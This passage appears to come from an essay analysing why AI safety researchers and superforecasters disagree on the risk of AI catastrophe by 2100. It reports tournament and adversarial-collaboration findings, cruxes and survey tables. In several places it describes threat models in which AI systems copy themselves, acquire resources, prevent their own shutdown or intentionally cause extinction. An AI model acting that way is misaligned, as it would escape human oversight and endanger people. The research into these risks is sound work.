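The experts' advantage disappeared on climate technology. In 2024, machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. The superforecasters' median forecast had been 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Cheap hydrogen is not a frightening prospect, so something other than fear must have led the experts to expect more change than the superforecasters did. If specialists generally expect a lot to happen in their own field, AI experts would give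 higher probabilities to both rapid progress and disaster. Two climate questions are weak evidence for this pattern, but it would be worth checking in other fields.

Faster expected progress could explain only part of the gap in risk estimates. The LEAP experts' medians for an AI catastrophe by 2100 were 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose both groups accept those figures and consider only these two scenarios, but one group gives rapid progress a 25% chance and the other gives it 10%. Their overall estimates would be 4% and 2.8%, a ratio of 1.4, whereas the ratio in the tournament was 5.6. Even if one group were certain of rapid progress and the other of slow progress, the ratio would be only 5, so the groups must also disagree about how dangerous a given level of AI would be.

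Their expectations for 2030 differ more. The experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. That ratio is slightly larger than the eightfold one for extinction from AI by 2100, although the arrival of artificial general intelligence is not in itself a disaster.

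### Eight weeks of argument

After the tournament, some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for worry, and others thought the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them. In April and May 2023, the institute tested both ideas in the project with 22 people, an *adversarial collaboration* in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

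The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them, and the organisers expected them to give estimates above 10%. The two groups therefore represent the ends of the debate, not experts and superforecasters in general.

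Participants read background material, argued on an online forum and met opponents in one-to-one video calls. In the calls, they had to summarise each other's views before looking for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change someone's mind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, leaving a gap of about 20 percentage points. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

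Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups for the best arguments on each side, they gave similar lists. People can repeat an argument without understanding why others find it convincing, but 80 hours is far more than most people ever spend considering the other side of a debate.

The lists also offer tentative evidence against dread as an explanation. The sceptics were much more likely than the concerned group to name precaution as one of the best arguments for concern. This is the argument that people should take an extremely dangerous possibility seriously even if it is unlikely. The concerned participants mostly cited the speed of AI progress, the difficulty of controlling what an AI system wants, and the incentives for companies to be careless. If they had raised their estimates because underestimating the danger would be disastrous,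 one might expect more of them to mention that reason. But they may have done so without realising it, and the lists don't show how anyone arrived at an estimate.

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which they expected to be able to settle by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, one at 22.9% and the other at 0.2%, the effects would be:

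| METR's finding by the end of 2030 | Concerned participant's estimate | Sceptic's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has these abilities | 30.5% | 0.22% | About 30 points |
| No such finding | 19.4% | 0.20% | About 19 points |

If each result is weighted by how likely the pair thought it was, the gap would shrink by only about one percentage point. It would shrink because the concerned participant would probably become less worried, not because both participants would move toward each other's view.

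The sceptics' estimates were so low that no crux could have been expected to move them much. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising that to 1%, because a tenth of 1% is 0.1%. The weak cruxes therefore don't prove that developments before 2030 are irrelevant. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if METR had found these abilities. But the median sceptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance, compared with a median of 25% in the concerned group.

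### Base rates and causal arguments

The two groups also started from different assumptions about how to forecast something that has never happened. The sceptics tended to begin with *base rates*, the frequencies of similar events in the past. Humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, new technologies usually spread more slowly than their inventors expect, and many predictions of technological disaster have not come true. A forecaster who starts from this record needs strong evidence to reach a probability of even 1%.

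The concerned participants relied more on causal arguments about AI. They argued that companies are trying to build systems more capable than people, that nobody knows how to control what goals such systems will have, and that taking resources and preventing its own shutdown might help a system achieve almost any goal. They thought past technologies were a poor guide because none could outthink its makers. The sceptics replied that arguments with many steps often sound convincing but turn out to be wrong, and that they would worry more if someone demonstrated the dangerous behaviour in a real system.

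The concerned participants also used base rates, but different ones. They pointed out that many large mammals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. One of them lowered an estimate during the project after learning more about how often this had happened. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out humanity or that humanity would survive alongside something much smarter.

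One concerned participant said the two groups differed in which outcome they treated as the default. An invented example shows how much this can matter. A sceptic might think that five things have to go wrong before AI can destroy humanity, each with a 25% chance once the earlier ones have happened, which makes the risk about 0.1%. A worried person might think that three things have to go right for humanity to survive, each with a 91% chance, which makes the chance of survival 75% and the risk 25%. These risks match the two groups' initial medians, and neither calculation takes into account how bad extinction would be.

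Both methods are easy to misuse by treating the steps as independent. A sceptic who does this will underestimate the risk if early failures make later ones more likely, while a worried person who does it will overestimate the risk if a society that gets one safeguard right is likely to get the others right too. Asking each person to do the calculation both ways might bring their answers closer together, and it would be easy to try.

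A general belief that societies are fragile would be another such starting point. Karger hopes to test for this belief by asking how close the world came to nuclear disaster during the Cold War. The question is useful because it isn't about AI or the future, although dread could also raise estimates of past dangers.

### The next thousand years

The two groups' similar estimates for the next thousand years came from a survey that also asked about shorter periods. It covered a broader set of outcomes than existential catastrophe, including the loss of at least half the human population and a fall in average wellbeing to below 4 out of 10. The medians were:

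| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

(The whole-period figures come from the medians for none of the outcomes happening, so the rows don't have to add up.)

Nearly everyone expected AI to surpass people at most economically valuable mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. But the sceptics expected that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind, and that society might choose not to use the most powerful systems widely. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450.

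Disagreement about timing explains the gap better than dread does. If dread made the concerned participants overestimate every terrible outcome from AI, they should also have given much higher figures than the sceptics for the whole thousand years, but they gave 40% and the sceptics gave 30%.

However, the survey changed the range of outcomes as well as the period. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the broader set of outcomes by the same date, it was less than 5 times as high, and extending the period to a thousand years reduced the ratio to 1.3. In percentage points, the gap grew from 20 to 27 with the broader outcomes, then shrank to 10 with the longer period. Timing therefore accounts for all of the convergence in percentage points, but including milder outcomes accounts for most of the fall in the ratio. A severity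 effect would also make the ratio largest for the worst outcomes. A thousand-year question about extinction alone would show whether timing or severity matters more.

The agreement is less impressive for two other reasons. The organisers chose the groups because they disagreed about AI risk in this century, so the groups would probably disagree less about almost anything else. People also tend to give middling probabilities when they have no idea, and what AI will do by 3023 is very hard to predict.

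The evidence about mechanism is stronger because it compares outcomes of equal severity. The survey divided extinction from AI by 2100 according to its cause:

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics | Concerned median divided by sceptics' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% | 600 |
| AI unintentionally causes extinction | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% | 17 |
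| People's misuse of AI causes a large fall in wellbeing | 2% | 4% | 0.5 |

Everyone dies in each of the first three cases, but the ratio is 600 when AI intends to kill people and 17 when people use AI to do it, so the severity of extinction can't explain the difference. The groups evidently disagree about whether AI systems will develop goals of their own that lead them to kill everyone. The sceptics accepted that such goals were possible but saw no reason to expect them over the many harmless goals an AI might have. They were also more pessimistic than the other group about misuse that leaves people alive but miserable, so they aren't more optimistic about everything.

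Some people may find killer machines more frightening than human killers, which could raise the first ratio. But this would be a fear of a particular cause, and it would have to be extremely strong to produce a 35-fold difference between two ways for humanity to end.

The project also provides some evidence against the idea that forecasts of rapid economic growth reflect a fear of losing control of AI. The median probability of growth above 15% in a single year by 2070 was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics. But six of the 11 concerned participants said that such growth would make them less worried about catastrophe, mostly because it would suggest that people had managed to control powerful AI.

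### Loyalty, reputation and unfamiliarity

Social pressure could push either group away from what its members would conclude on their own. An AI safety expert's working relationships, and perhaps salary, depend on the danger being real, so colleagues might see an estimate of 0.1% as a betrayal. Superforecasters are respected for their record of sober predictions, and one who said 25% might seem to have lost their judgment.

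Rosenberg and colleagues found that each side trusted its own people. One possible crux was whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers (who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would halve their estimates of existential catastrophe by 2030. This question was the second most informative of the short-term questions for the concerned group but made no difference to the median sceptic. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried.

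This may be reasonable, though it looks like loyalty. If someone whose judgment you trust has changed their mind by 2030, they have probably seen evidence that would change yours too. Rosenberg and colleagues think this explanation is more likely than loyalty. But each side decides whose judgment to trust partly by who already agrees with it, so a group could remain wrong for a long time without anyone in it being dishonest.

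The effect of reputation is harder to test. Rosenberg and colleagues gave every participant an alias in the published report, so outsiders could not praise or blame individuals, and the groups still disagreed. But a person who has held a view for years may go on defending it in private. To measure how much reputation matters to each group, researchers could randomly tell some forecasters that their names will appear beside their estimates and others that nobody will ever know who they are.

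Unfamiliarity with AI is a more plausible explanation for the superforecasters' low estimates. They did worse than the experts at forecasting AI benchmarks, and one sceptic in the collaboration admitted that a question about the price of computing power was completely outside their expertise. But if ignorance were the main reason, the sceptics should have grown more worried as they learned more. They read a long series of essays on AI risk, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere, yet their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points. They may have needed years of technical work rather than weeks of reading, but that would be very hard to test.

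Personality might also explain part of the gap. The sceptics spent more time on each question and met more deadlines, which suggests they were more conscientious, and some early readers of the report guessed the concerned group was more open to new experiences. The institute did not measure either trait. The organisers paid both groups by the hour, for up to ten hours a week, so a sceptic with more free time could look more conscientious than a busy researcher.

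Karger and colleagues would find it puzzling that neither side moved in the original tournament if participants had weighed the evidence impartially and updated by Bayes' rule. They therefore favour the idea that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views. In support, they cite the fact that the most worried people made extreme forecasts only for the distant future, but this pattern could arise without such bias. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous around 2050 should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The evidence is also mostly about the worried side, perhaps because a high forecast is easier to recognise as extreme. In the later collaboration, one sceptic put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at one in a billion, which is at least as extreme as 65%, the highest estimate in the concerned group. And although looking for confirming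 evidence can keep people from converging, it doesn't explain why their initial forecasts differed so much.

The discussions may also have given participants little reason to change their forecasts. Two well-read people have usually already heard each other's main arguments, and neither can produce new facts about 2100. An impartial person might still move towards an opponent out of respect for their judgment, but that respect was mostly missing in the collaboration.

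The explanations overlap, and several could be true at once. Their main predictions compare with the evidence as follows:

| Explanation | What it predicts | How it fares |
|---|---|---|
| Worried people become experts | Groups chosen for concern give higher estimates than other specialists | Strong for safety leaders (25% against 5% in ESPAI); weaker for the tournament, since ESPAI's researchers were also at 5% |
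| Experts expect faster AI progress | Experts give AI milestones higher probabilities, and people who expect more progress worry more | The experts did give higher probabilities, but short-run forecasts hardly differed between the most and least worried participants |
| Sceptics start from base rates, worried people from causal arguments | The gap survives discussion even when both sides understand each other | Fits the collaboration well |
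| The sides disagree about when AI will become dangerous | The gap shrinks over longer periods | It shrank from 27 points to 10 for the same set of outcomes |
| The sides disagree about how AI could cause harm | The gap varies between equally terrible outcomes | It did, from 17-fold to 600-fold for extinction |
| Loyalty and professional concern raise experts' estimates | Experts follow their colleagues more than outsiders | They did, but so did the sceptics, and trust in colleagues' judgment would look the same |
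| Reputation lowers superforecasters' estimates | Estimates rise when forecasters are anonymous | No direct test |
| Superforecasters know too little about AI | Their estimates rise as they learn more | Sceptics moved only from 0.10% to 0.12%, though superforecasters did underestimate AI progress |
| People look for evidence that confirms their views | Neither side moves, especially on distant questions | Fits the tournament, but doesn't explain the original gap |
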